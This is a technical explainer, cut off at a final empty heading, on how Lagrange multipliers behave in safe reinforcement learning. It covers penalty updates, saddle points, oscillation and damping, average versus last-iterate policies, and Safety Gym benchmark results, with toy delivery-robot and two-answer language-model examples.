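# How Lagrange multipliers behave when safety constraints are trained as learned penalties

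## How a safety constraint becomes a learned penalty

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, called the cost, which measures harm, such as near-collisions by a delivery robot or dangerous text from a language model. The designer sets a limit on the cost and looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward within that limit.

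Most reinforcement learning algorithms maximize a single number and have no separate way to enforce a limit. Engineers therefore often turn the limit into a penalty. They multiply the quantity being limited, called the cost, by a weight, subtract the result from the reward, and train on the difference. The weight is hard to choose. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) trained six simulated robots to move while keeping average motor torque under 25 percent. With a fixed weight of 0.1, the humanoid robot exceeded the limit, at 28.5 percent. The same weight reduced the torque of a simulated runner called HalfCheetah to 13.87 percent, but its reward was −0.4, compared with 2,989.5 without a penalty. When the algorithm adjusted the weight during training, the humanoid finished at 24.3 percent. HalfCheetah finished slightly over the limit, at 26.7 percent,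 but with a reward of 1,547.1.

The adjustable weight, λ, is a Lagrange multiplier, named after Joseph-Louis Lagrange, who used such weights in the eighteenth century to solve problems with constraints. A learned multiplier changes alongside the behaviour it penalizes, so it can oscillate, overshoot or grow without bound. The safety of the finished system depends partly on whether the multiplier settles and at what value.

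### The constrained problem

A policy, π, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In modern systems it is usually a neural network, and training changes the network's parameters. J_R(π) stands for the total reward to expect from following the policy, and J_C(π) for the total cost. In long tasks designers usually discount both totals, so that a reward or cost t steps ahead counts for γᵗ of its face value, with γ a little below 1. The budget d is the most expected cost the designer allows. The problem is then:

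maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

When the next situation depends only on the current situation and the current action, this problem is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a delivery robot takes one of three routes on each shift.

| Route | Parcels delivered (reward) | Expected near-collisions (cost) |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 40 | 0 |
| Middle | 80 | 2 |
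| Short | 100 | 6 |

The budget is 3 near-collisions per shift. The middle route stays within the budget but leaves part of it unused. The best policy takes the middle route on three shifts in four and the short route on the fourth, which gives an expected cost of 3 and an expected reward of 85 parcels. The best policy may have to randomize like this when there is a constraint, whereas without one, some single route is always at least as good as any mixture. The budget applies only to the average, so the robot still has 6 expected near-collisions on each shift when it takes the short route.

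### The penalty and its update

The Lagrangian combines reward and limit in one expression:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The bracket is the amount by which expected cost exceeds the budget. For a fixed λ the term λd is a constant, so it has no effect on which policy is best, and maximizing L amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning on a modified reward: the original reward minus λ times the cost. Training alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and changing λ by the rule

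λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C − d))

where α is a step size. Overspending raises the multiplier, underspending lowers it, and the maximum keeps it from going negative and turning into a bonus for harm. Because the policy is the "primal" variable of the problem and the multiplier the "dual" one, researchers call the procedure primal-dual training. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of an open-source library for safe reinforcement learning, gives the same rule and applies it after each round of policy updates.

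Here are three updates for the robot, with α = 1 and λ starting at zero. Each time, the robot takes the route that maximizes reward minus λ times cost.

| Update | λ before | Long | Middle | Short | Route taken and its cost | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 80 | 100 | Short, 6 | 0 + (6 − 3) = 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 40 | 74 | 82 | Short, 6 | 3 + (6 − 3) = 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 40 | 68 | 64 | Middle, 2 | 6 + (2 − 3) = 5 |

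The first update doesn't change the robot's behaviour, because a penalty of 3 parcels per near-collision is still too small to move it off the short route. The second update raises λ to 6, which is slightly too high, and the third lowers it to 5, where the middle and short routes tie at 70. The next update depends on which of the two the robot takes (the middle route lowers λ to 4, the short route raises it to 8), so a multiplier can oscillate around its target without settling.

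OmniSafe warns that a large step size or starting value for the multiplier can leave the system with little reward, while a small one can leave it violating the constraint. It also lists overshoot as a known problem with the method.

### The saddle point and the price of budget

The goal of training is a saddle point, meaning a policy π* and a multiplier λ* such that no other policy raises L while λ stays at λ*, and no other multiplier lowers L while the policy stays at π*. For the robot, π* is the three-to-one mixture and λ* is 5, which gives L = 85. With λ held at 5, the long route alone gives 55 and either of the others alone gives 85, so no policy does better. Changing λ doesn't affect L, because the mixture uses exactly its budget and the bracket is therefore zero.

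*Nonlinear Programming*, by Kuhn and Tucker, proved that for concave problems, finding a constrained maximum is equivalent to finding a saddle point. This theorem does not generally apply to reinforcement learning with neural networks, because reward and cost are in general not concave functions of a network's parameters. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) showed that over the set of all policies, the smallest value over λ of max_π L(π, λ) still equals the best reward within the budget if rewards are bounded and some policy stays strictly under the budget. A gap may open when policies are limited to those a neural network can represent, but the paper's bound on that gap shrinks in proportion to the network's approximation error.

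At a saddle point the product λ*(J_C(π*) − d) is zero. This condition, called complementary slackness, means that the multiplier can be positive only if the budget binds. If the robot's budget is raised to 7, the robot can take the short route on every shift and stay below it. The limit then doesn't reduce the reward the robot can earn, and λ* is 0.

When the budget does bind, λ* is the reward gained per unit of extra budget. Raising the robot's budget from 3 near-collisions to 4 lets it take the short route on half its shifts, and reward rises from 85 to 90 parcels, so λ* is 5 parcels per near-collision. Kuhn and Tucker already interpreted multipliers as prices. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same quantity as the slope of the best achievable return plotted against cost. Where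 the curve is steep, tightening the limit reduces the return sharply.

The rate at which extra near-collisions add parcels depends on the current budget. Between budgets of 0 and 2, the robot is choosing between the long and middle routes, and each extra near-collision allowed adds 20 parcels. Above 6, allowing another adds none. At a budget of exactly 2, the rate has no single value, because raising the budget by one adds 5 parcels while lowering it by one loses 20. Every λ from 5 to 20 is then an optimal multiplier.

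Knowing λ* is also not enough to solve the constrained problem. With λ fixed at 5, the correct mixture maximizes the robot's penalized reward, but so does taking the short route on every shift, which uses twice the budget. Something other than λ* has to select the correct policy from those that maximize the penalized reward. Spoor and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that training with λ fixed at λ* is equivalent to solving the constrained problem.

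### How large the multiplier can be

If some policy stays under the budget with room to spare, λ* cannot be arbitrarily large. The margin s by which the policy stays under is its slack, and the existence of a policy with positive slack is Slater's condition. Call that policy π₀, so that J_C(π₀) ≤ d − s. At λ* the largest value of the Lagrangian over all policies equals J_R(π*), the best reward within the budget. The value at π₀ cannot exceed that maximum, which gives

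J_R(π*) ≥ J_R(π₀) − λ*(J_C(π₀) − d) ≥ J_R(π₀) + λ* × s

and, after rearranging,

λ* ≤ (J_R(π*) − J_R(π₀)) / s

For the robot, the long route has a slack of 3 and a reward of 40, so λ* is at most (85 − 40) / 3 = 15. The middle route has a slack of 1, but its reward of 80 is much closer to the optimum, so it gives a bound of (85 − 80) / 1 = 5, which is the exact value of λ*. A designer who knows a safe policy with a reasonably good reward can therefore bound the multiplier quite closely, while a policy that is safe only because it does nothing gives a much looser bound.

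*Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses the bound to set a cap on the multiplier. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, total discounted reward is at most 1/(1 − γ), so λ* is at most 1/((1 − γ)s), where s is the slack. The paper caps λ at twice that value. With γ = 0.99, the cap is 200 for a slack of 1 and 2,000 for a slack of 0.1.

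The upper bound on λ disappears when no policy leaves slack in the constraint. If the robot's budget is 0, only the long route meets the constraint, and every λ of 20 or more is optimal. If the designer closes the long route and sets the budget at 1, even the safest policy exceeds it by 1, so each update raises λ by at least α and λ grows without bound.

### Where the method comes from

The update is older than reinforcement learning. It appears in Uzawa's *Iterative Methods for Concave Programming*, a chapter in Arrow, Hurwicz and Uzawa's 1958 book of mathematical economics, *Studies in linear and non-linear programming*. The chapter treats the multiplier as the "imputed" price of a scarce input to production. A planner sets a price, finds the most profitable level of production at that price, then raises the price if demand for the input exceeds supply and lowers it if supply exceeds demand,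 but never below zero. The chapter also contains the bound on λ*.

Uzawa proved that the multiplier comes as close as desired to its correct value if the step size is small enough. The main proofs assumed that the objective is strictly concave, so that each multiplier value has a single best response. The robot's objective is not strictly concave, because its expected reward is linear in the share of shifts on each route, and two routes can tie. For linear problems, Uzawa subtracted a small quadratic term from the objective to break such ties, and showed that if the term is small enough, the resulting optimum also solves the original problem.

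The study of constrained decision processes matured in operations research. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, studied the Lagrangian approach together with pairs of linear programs and showed that under certain conditions their values are equal. Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) is the standard book on the subject. Its publisher, Routledge, describes a controller that has to balance delays, losses and throughput, so the motive was not robot safety.

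These methods need a model of how actions change the situation. Borkar (2005), in *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained markov decision processes*, brought the multiplier into learning from experience. In an actor-critic algorithm, the actor selects actions and the critic estimates how much reward will follow. Borkar's analysis draws on the envelope theorem of economics. For the Lagrangian, the theorem implies that when λ changes slightly, the change in max L(π, λ) depends only on the overspend of the current best policy, and the policy's own adjustment can be ignored. An algorithm can therefore find the right direction for λ by measuring cost.

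Tessler and colleagues extended the scheme to deep neural networks. Their algorithm gives the actor and critic the penalized reward at every step and updates the multiplier using the measured value of the original constraint.

### What the convergence proofs assume and promise

The proofs by Borkar and by Tessler and colleagues rest on a separation of timescales. The policy learns quickly and the multiplier λ slowly, so λ is almost constant while the policy adapts, and the policy is effectively fully adapted to the current λ at each multiplier update. Tessler and colleagues express this requirement through conditions on the two sequences of step sizes. Each sequence must sum to infinity, so that learning cannot stall too early. The squares of each sequence must have a finite sum, so that random errors die away. The ratio of the multiplier's step size to the policy's must shrink to zero. Step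 sizes of 1/k^0.6 for the policy and 1/k for the multiplier, where k counts the updates, meet these conditions.

If the noise is bounded and the parameters stay in a bounded region, the policy and multiplier then converge with probability 1 to a fixed point. This point is only a local solution, and the conditions so far don't guarantee that it is within the budget. To guarantee that, Tessler and colleagues must also assume that every local minimum of expected cost is within the budget, and they need the multiplier to have no upper limit. If the assumption about local minima fails, they write, one can only treat the constraint as a regularizing term, with its maximum strength set by the cap on λ.

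The paper's own experiments don't meet the theorem's conditions. In the robot tasks, the multiplier's learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁷, lower than the policy's 3 × 10⁻⁴, but it was multiplied by only 1 − 10⁻⁹ at each decay step. Even a million decay steps would reduce it by only about 0.1 percent. The theorem requires step sizes that shrink toward zero, and this rate is nearly constant, so the theorem is better evidence that the idea is sound than that any particular run will converge.

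The theorem also applies only in the limit. It does not bound how far cost exceeds the budget during training, or how long the excess can last. This hardly matters for a simulated robot, but when a machine learns in a real building, any violations during training happen in that building.

Ding and colleagues proved a guarantee for a finite number of updates, T, in problems with finitely many situations and actions and with exact gradients. On average over training, reward falls short of the constrained optimum by at most 7/((1 − γ)²√T), and the average constraint violation shrinks at the same 1/√T rate. The constants are large enough that with γ = 0.9, where total reward can be at most 10, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 1 takes 490,000 updates. This is a worst-case figure, and actual runs may do far better.

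Averaging can also hide violations. A run that alternates between exceeding the limit by 2 and staying 2 below it meets the limit on average, although half of its policies break it. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) points out that guarantees about the average hold for a policy drawn at random from the whole course of training, whereas engineers usually deploy the final policy, called the last iterate. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) surveys several methods that do guarantee the last iterate. Some still need separate timescales, and some add a regularizing term, much as Uzawa did for linear programs.

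### Three meanings of "safety first"

A designer who says that safety comes before reward may have any of three rules in mind.

- **Strict priority**, or lexicographic order, makes cost as low as it can be and lets reward choose only among policies that tie for the lowest cost.
- **Threshold priority** allows no amount of reward to justify exceeding the budget, but attaches no penalty to cost below it.
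- **A trade-off** sets a finite exchange rate, at which enough reward outweighs any given cost.

Under strict priority, the delivery robot takes the long route on every shift, delivering 40 parcels with no near-collisions. Under threshold priority with a budget of 3 near-collisions, it mixes the middle and short routes three to one, averaging 85 parcels and 3 near-collisions. Under a trade-off that subtracts 4 parcels for each near-collision, it always takes the short route, with 100 parcels and 6 near-collisions, because 100 − 24 = 76 is higher than the middle route's 80 − 8 = 72.

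The CMDP expresses threshold priority. Spoor and colleagues describe the underlying view as saturation, meaning that once cost is under the threshold, reducing it further does not make the system any safer. This is plausible for motor wear but much less so for injuries. Strict priority is the special case in which the budget equals the lowest achievable cost. No policy has any slack in that case, so the bound on λ* no longer applies.

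Threshold priority and a trade-off can be hard to tell apart on a single fixed problem. Paternain and colleagues point out that budgets and fixed weights trace the same Pareto front, the set of policies that can't be improved on one objective without getting worse on the other. The two differ when the rewards change. Suppose a trade-off at 15 parcels per near-collision puts the robot on the middle route, comfortably within the budget of 3, and the short route then becomes worth 200 parcels. At the old rate, the short route now scores 110 after the penalty against the middle route's 50, so the robot switches to it and near-collisions rise to 6. A learned multiplier would instead climb to a new λ* of about 26.7, where the best policy within the budget splits its shifts evenly between the long and short routes and holds expected cost at 3.

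λ can reach the value needed to enforce the constraint only if training runs long enough and any cap on λ is high enough. Until then, λ only sets an exchange rate between reward and safety. If the designer caps λ at 20, it never reaches the required value, and the robot takes the short route on every shift, at twice the safety budget.

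## A two-answer problem in which the multiplier circles

The delivery robot's multiplier can oscillate around 5 without settling there. The same can happen in a problem with only two possible answers, which is small enough to solve by hand. A language model repeatedly receives the same question and gives either a harmful answer or a safe one. The harmful answer has a reward of 1, because the person asking finds it more useful, and a cost of 1. The safe answer has a reward and cost of 0. If the model gives the harmful answer with probability p, its expected reward and expected cost are both p. The budget limits expected cost to 0.2, so the best policy gives the harmful answer one time in five.

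The Lagrangian is

L(p, λ) = p − λ(p − 0.2) = (1 − λ)p + 0.2λ

No fixed λ makes the right policy, p = 0.2, the only best response. If λ is below 1, raising p raises L, so the best response is p = 1, five times the budget. If λ is above 1, the best response is p = 0. At the optimal multiplier, λ = 1, the term in p vanishes and L is 0.2 for every p, so the right policy only ties with others, as it did with the delivery robot.

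Suppose instead that training updates λ with α = 0.1 and finds the best policy again after every update. λ starts at 0, where the model always gives the harmful answer, and each update raises λ by 0.1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.08. After 13 updates λ is 1.04 and the model switches to the safe answer. Each update now lowers λ by 0.02, until λ falls below 1 and the model switches back. From then on, p is 1 at about one update in five and 0 at the rest. A smaller α shrinks the swings in λ, but p still jumps between 0 and 1.

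### Why gradient steps circle the solution

Real training rarely re-optimizes the policy completely. It nudges the policy a little in the direction that raises L. If p itself is the trainable parameter and η is the policy's step size, the two updates are

p ← p + η(1 − λ)

λ ← λ + α(p − 0.2)

For very small steps they behave like a pair of differential equations, in which a dot stands for the rate of change over time:

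ṗ = η(1 − λ), λ̇ = α(p − 0.2)

The speed of each variable depends only on how far the other is from its target. Suppose p starts too high, with λ at 1. At first p stays still while λ rises. Once λ is above 1, p begins to fall. When p reaches its budget of 0.2, λ stops rising but is at its highest, so p is falling at its fastest and drops below the budget. λ then starts to fall, and when it is back at 1, p is at its lowest, so λ keeps falling past its target too.

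Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives p̈ = −ηα(p − 0.2), the equation of a weight on a frictionless spring. The quantity α(p − 0.2)² + η(λ − 1)² is constant along the path because the two terms in its derivative cancel. The path is therefore an ellipse (a circle if η = α), and one turn takes 2π/√(ηα) units of time. Seung (2019), in *Convergence of gradient descent-ascent analyzed as a Newtonian dynamical system with dissipation*, shows that when one variable descends and the other ascends, every path on the function xy is a periodic orbit, but every path converges on (x² − y²)/2, which is the same surface turned by 45 degrees. The two-answer Lagrangian can be written as 0.2 − (p − 0.2)(λ − 1), so it behaves like xy.

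If p and λ take finite steps and both update from their old values, each step follows a tangent to the circle and lands slightly outside it. The quantity conserved on the circle then grows by a factor of 1 + ηα per step, so the distance from the solution grows by a factor of √(1 + ηα). For η = α = 0.1, a turn takes about 63 steps and the distance grows by about 37 percent per turn. Cutting both step sizes to 0.01 reduces the growth to about 3 percent per turn, but no positive step size removes it.

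The growth stops only when the path reaches the limits on p or λ. A run with η = α = 0.1 that starts at p = 0.3 and λ = 1 reaches p = 0 during its third turn. The floor at zero then stops the growth in each later turn, and the run repeats a loop in which p ranges from 0 to about 0.43 and λ from about 0.78 to 1.25.

The order of the updates also matters. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) uses the same pair of equations as a test case in its study of image generators trained against a second network. It derives the growth factor for simultaneous steps and shows that alternating steps, which update the second variable using the new value of the first, stay bounded but do not converge. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) proves that alternating steps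 stay bounded across a wider class of such problems if the step size is below a limit. Alternating the updates of p and λ therefore stops the outward drift, but the model keeps circling its budget.

The circling doesn't depend on treating p as a raw parameter. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* includes a test with two actions that is equivalent to the two-answer problem with a budget of 0.3. The test ran Ding and colleagues' natural policy gradient method for 1,000 steps. This method multiplies each action's probability by an exponential factor and rescales, so probabilities stay between 0 and 1, but the policy still oscillated.

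### Curvature as friction

*Stability and instability in saddle point dynamics* (2017) points out that gradient methods for saddle points can oscillate forever without the strict concavity that Uzawa assumed. The two-answer problem becomes strictly concave if the reward has diminishing returns, for instance if it is p − (m/2)p², with m between 0 and 1. Because m is below 1, more harm still earns more reward all the way up to p = 1, so the budget still binds.

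The best response to any λ between 1 − m and 1 is now p = (1 − λ)/m. The optimal multiplier is 1 − 0.2m, and fixing λ at that value makes p = 0.2 the only best response. But the fixed weight has to be accurate. With m = 0.5 the correct value is 0.9, and a designer who chose 0.8 would get p = 0.4, twice the budget. A given error in λ changes p more when m is smaller.

Expected reward in a one-step problem is linear in the probabilities, so the curvature often comes from an added term, commonly an entropy bonus, which is a small reward for keeping the policy random. At p = 0.2, a bonus of strength τ adds curvature of 6.25τ. In the two-action test, *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* combined an entropy bonus of strength 0.01 with a slight decay of the multiplier, and the run settled with a constraint violation close to zero.

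With curvature, the policy's equation becomes ṗ = η(1 − mp − λ). Differentiating again and substituting for λ̇ gives

p̈ + ηm ṗ + ηα(p − 0.2) = 0

The middle term is friction: it opposes the motion of p in proportion to its speed. Engineers describe such a system by its damping ratio, which here is

ζ = (m/2)√(η/α)

When the ratio is below 1, p oscillates around the budget in shrinking swings, and when it is 1 or above, p approaches the budget without oscillating. With m = 0.5 and equal step sizes, the ratio is 0.25, and each swing is about 44 percent as large as the one before. Because m is below 1, equal step sizes always give a ratio below one half, so p always oscillates. If the steps are simultaneous, the friction must also outweigh the outward drift, which requires m to be larger than α.

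Slowing the multiplier raises the damping ratio, because the policy can then keep up with λ. With m = 0.5, the ratio reaches 1 when α is one-sixteenth of η. The proofs by Borkar and by Tessler and colleagues rely on this separation of timescales. Slowing the multiplier helps only if there is some curvature. When m = 0, the damping ratio is zero at every step size, and slowing the multiplier only stretches the ellipse, so p swings farther for the same swing in λ.

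### What a slow multiplier costs

A slow multiplier makes the approach smooth but allows more harm early on. λ rises only when harm exceeds the budget, so raising it from 0 to its final value λ* takes a total excess of λ*/α, net of any shortfall along the way. The following figures use m = 0.5, η = 0.1 and λ* = 0.9. The peak values are for continuous time, with p starting at the budget.

| | α = 0.1 | α = 0.00625 |
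|---|---|---|
| Damping ratio | 0.25 | 1 |
| Highest p if λ starts 0.1 too low | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Net overspending, summed over updates, if λ starts at 0 | 9 | 144 |

A net overspend of 144 is equivalent to giving the harmful answer every time for 180 updates. With the faster multiplier, the overspend is equivalent to about 11 such updates. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) object to the convergence proofs because, if the multiplier has to move more slowly than the policy, training may pass through many policies that break the constraint before the penalty takes full effect.

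The table also helps reconcile the damping formula with a result from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. Stooke and colleagues found there that raising the multiplier's learning rate reduced both the period and the size of the swings in cost until they disappeared. In the two-answer problem too, a faster multiplier gives a lower first peak, because λ corrects p before p has gone far. As long as p oscillates, its swings die away at the rate ηm/2 whatever the value of α. A low damping ratio therefore means more swings before the system settles, but they may still be smaller than the single long excursion that a slow multiplier allows.

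### Platt and Barr's general result

In *Constrained Differential Optimization* (1988), Platt and Barr had already worked out the friction argument for problems with many variables. They wanted neural networks to solve optimization problems by evolving their state under differential equations. The task was to minimize a function f(x) subject to g(x) = 0. In the two-answer problem, f is the negative of the reward and g is the overspend, p − 0.2.

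Their first observation was that running gradient descent on x and λ together does not work, because the solution is a saddle point and the system moves away from it. Reversing the sign for the multiplier gives

ẋ = −∇f − λ∇g, λ̇ = g(x)

Combining the two equations, as for p above, gives a damped oscillator:

ẍ + Aẋ + g∇g = 0, where A = ∇²f + λ∇²g

Here ∇² is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how a function curves in every direction, and A is the damping matrix. As in mechanics, the system has a total energy, ½|ẋ|² + ½g², where the first term comes from motion and the second from violating the constraint. This energy changes at the rate −ẋᵀAẋ. If A is positive definite, this rate is negative whenever x is moving. If x and λ also stay bounded, the system loses its energy and settles where the constraint holds. With both step sizes set to 1, the damping matrix of the two-answer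 problem is the single number m. When m is 0, the energy stays constant and the path is the circle.

Both conditions can fail. Platt and Barr give the example of requiring x = 0 and x = 1 at once, which sends the multipliers to infinity. They also saw undamped oscillation in a network with a linear objective that had to recover a clean code pattern from a noisy signal. They stopped it by adding a quadratic penalty, (c/2)g², which increases the damping but vanishes where the constraint holds, so it does not move the solution. Any c from 0.02 to 2.0 worked. In the two-answer problem, this penalty would damp the cycle just as reward curvature of m = c does. Stooke and colleagues get similar damping by letting λ respond to the current overspend as well as the accumulated overspend.

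A positive definite A is hard to achieve with a modern policy network, because neither the reward nor the cost curves consistently in one direction as the network's parameters change. The second part of A is multiplied by λ, so wherever expected cost curves downward, a larger multiplier weakens the damping. This can happen when the policy is far over budget and λ is climbing. The result explains well how a run behaves near a solution where A is positive definite, but it doesn't guarantee that the run will reach one.

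Seung later showed that the damping can come from either the descending or the ascending variables. It is enough for the function to curve upward more in the descending variables than in the ascending ones. The ordinary Lagrangian is linear in λ, so all the curvature has to come from the policy unless the designer subtracts a term such as (μ/2)λ² to make the multiplier decay. In the two-answer problem this term damps the cycle even with m = 0, but p then settles at 0.2 + μ, which is over budget by μ. With μ = 0.01, a designer might accept the excess or offset it by lowering the budget.

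### The average policy and the last one

Even when nothing settles, the multiplier's update rule says something about the average. If λ never touches its floor at zero, adding up T updates gives

average of (p − 0.2) = (λ_T − λ₀)/(αT)

where λ₀ and λ_T are the multiplier's first and last values. If λ stays within 0.5 of its starting value for 1,000 updates and α is 0.1, the average overspend is at most 0.005. This holds however wildly p moves from one update to the next, and if λ does touch the floor, the average overspend can only be lower than the formula gives. The average iterate, which is the mixture of all policies visited during training, can therefore meet the budget while the last iterate may be anywhere on the circle. About half the points on the circle are over budget.

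*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) reports an experiment in which the standard method's oscillation left its last policy violating the constraint. Averaging across runs hides such oscillation because different runs are at different points in the cycle. In *ReLOAD* (2023), Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues trained a simulated walker to walk while keeping its height below a limit. The learning curves looked stable when averaged over several runs, but in a single run the walker alternated between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground.

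If the average policy is good, an operator of the two-answer model can deploy it by drawing a fresh policy from the mixture for every question, which gives each question a 0.2 chance of a harmful answer. If the operator instead draws one policy and keeps it, the fully re-optimized run described earlier gives about a one-in-five chance of deploying a model that always gives the harmful answer. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object to mixtures because any single policy drawn from one may break the constraint badly.

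In tasks with several steps, the choice of what to average also matters. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) warns against averaging the probability of each action in each situation, and mixes whole policies instead. For example, a robot at the edge of a road might have two policies. One steps off the kerb and keeps walking. The other stays on the kerb, so it never enters the road, but it would stop if it were there. Choosing one of the policies at the start of each trip is safe. Averaging their action probabilities makes the robot step off half the time and then stop in the road on half of those occasions, so it ends up standing in traffic on one trip in four.

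Mixing whole policies requires storing all of them. A language model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so keeping a copy from each of 1,000 updates would take 14 terabytes. Averaging the parameters would need only one extra copy, but a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, so the averaged network may not behave like the average of the policies. Moskovitz and colleagues tested this on a problem almost identical to the two-answer one, with reward equal to cost and a limit of one half. The average converged when the policy was stored in a table, but averaging the parameters of a neural network did not. Their remedy updates both variables using a prediction of the next gradient, so that the last policy itself converges.

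### Putting the switching to use

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, instead let the policy keep switching after training and keep the multiplier running to control it. In their example, an agent patrols three regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of the two outer regions, and otherwise as much time as possible in the centre. From the centre it must move to an outer region, and from an outer region it can either stay or return. The best policy chooses between its two options with equal probability at every step, which gives each region a third of the time.

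No fixed pair of weights leads to that policy. If both weights are below 1, the agent's best response is to return to the centre whenever it can, so it spends half its time there. If one region's weight is above 1 and larger than the other's, the best response is to stay in that region permanently. If both weights equal 1, every policy does equally well, as in the two-answer problem.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore train a single policy that receives λ as an additional input. During training they sample many values of λ, and the policy learns the best response to each. They apply the update rule for λ only once the agent is in operation. λ then starts at zero and changes after every block of steps according to how far the agent fell short of its requirements. The paper proves that the long-run averages satisfy the constraints with probability 1 if some policy meets all the requirements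 with room to spare, rewards are bounded, and measurements are unbiased. The average reward falls short of the optimum by at most αB²/2, where B bounds how far a single step can deviate from its requirement.

In the patrol example, the policy flipped from never staying in the first outer region to always staying there as that region's multiplier passed 1. Neither behaviour solves the problem, but over the whole run the agent spent a third of its time in the region. Ordinary primal-dual training produced the same switching with a long delay, because the policy had to relearn its best response each time. The multiplier passed 1 after about 382,000 updates, but the policy responded only at about 390,000. The delay let the multiplier rise higher and made the temporary violations larger. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also tested their method on a patrol of four regions, with requirements of 20,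 15, 10 and 5 percent of the agent's time, and all 100 runs met them.

In the two-answer problem, the method produces a model that answers harmfully when λ is below 1 and safely when it is above 1. λ tracks how far past answers have exceeded the harm limit in total. If λ starts at zero and updates after every answer with α = 0.1, the model first gives 13 harmful answers in a row, then about one in every five. Lowering α to 0.01 reduces the guaranteed limit on lost reward from 0.032 to 0.0032, but lengthens the opening run of harmful answers to about 125. Starting λ slightly above 1 would avoid this run.

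The method requires a reliable measurement of the constrained quantity for as long as the system operates. A patrolling robot can get this by timing its own visits, but a deployed language model would need a detector that recognizes harmful answers as the model gives them, and any harm the detector missed would not be counted.

A running total of the constraint can also enforce a stricter rule than a long-run average. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) adds such a total to the agent's state and keeps the penalty for exceeding the limit bounded. It contrasts this with an earlier design by Sootla and colleagues, in which the penalty becomes infinite once the total passes its limit. Under that design, a model that had reached the limit would have to give the safe answer from then on, however large the reward for the harmful one.

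## Safety Gym robots and controllers that damp the multiplier

The two-answer problem has one adjustable number and an exactly known cost, whereas a simulated robot's policy is a neural network, and each round of training gives only a noisy estimate of its cost. The usual test bed for such robots is OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of arenas in which robots do simple tasks among obstacles. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) describes the tasks and compares the first algorithms on them.

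### The tasks and PPO-Lagrangian

Safety Gym has three robots. Point moves in a plane with one control for turning and one for driving, Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs and twelve joint controls. Each robot has three tasks: reaching a series of goals, pressing a series of buttons, and pushing a box to a series of goals. It earns a small reward for getting closer and a large one for finishing. The arenas contain danger zones, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. Level 2 arenas hold more of these than level 1 arenas. DoggoGoal2, for example, is the task where Doggo reaches goals in a crowded level 2 arena. The layout changes in every episode, so a robot can't memorize a safe path.

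Each time step with an unsafe contact adds 1 to the episode's cost. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues set the limit on its total cost at 25, so a robot may spend up to 2.5 percent of its time in unsafe contact on average.

PPO-Lagrangian combines the standard multiplier update with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common training algorithm that discourages large policy changes in a single update. The main alternative was Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017. CPO also limits each policy change, but it keeps no multiplier between updates. At every update, it calculates a new penalty coefficient from approximations of reward and cost near the current policy.

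Ray and colleagues reported the results as fractions of those achieved on the same tasks by ordinary PPO, which ignores cost. Excess cost is the part of the final policy's cost above the budget.

| Algorithm | Return, all 18 tasks | Excess cost, all 18 tasks | Return, Doggo tasks | Excess cost, Doggo tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.00 | 0.021 |
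| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.552 | 1.065 |

PPO-Lagrangian removed nearly all the excess cost but lost three quarters of the return. CPO kept most of the return but left more than half of the excess cost, and on the Doggo tasks it exceeded the limit by more than PPO did. Ray and colleagues rank any policy that breaks the limit below every policy that keeps it, so they ranked CPO lower. This result contradicted the 2017 paper, in which CPO had enforced limits better.

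Ray and colleagues blame CPO's approximation errors. If CPO overestimates how much a penalty will reduce cost, it can repeat the mistake at every update. PPO-Lagrangian makes approximation errors too, but it probably recovers from them because its multiplier keeps rising for as long as the measured cost exceeds the budget.

Doggo's few contacts with hazards are weak evidence of success, since a robot that barely moves also touches few hazards. Ray and colleagues found that ordinary PPO could teach Doggo to walk and that the constrained algorithms could keep Point safe while it did useful work, but none of the algorithms learned safe walking well. They tuned each algorithm by hand, ran only three random seeds per task, and warn that the figures are not the best each algorithm could achieve.

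The table covers only the end of training. For training as a whole, Ray and colleagues recommend the average cost per step, but they acknowledge that a run with large oscillations can have the same average as a steady one.

### Accumulated violation and the quarter-cycle lag

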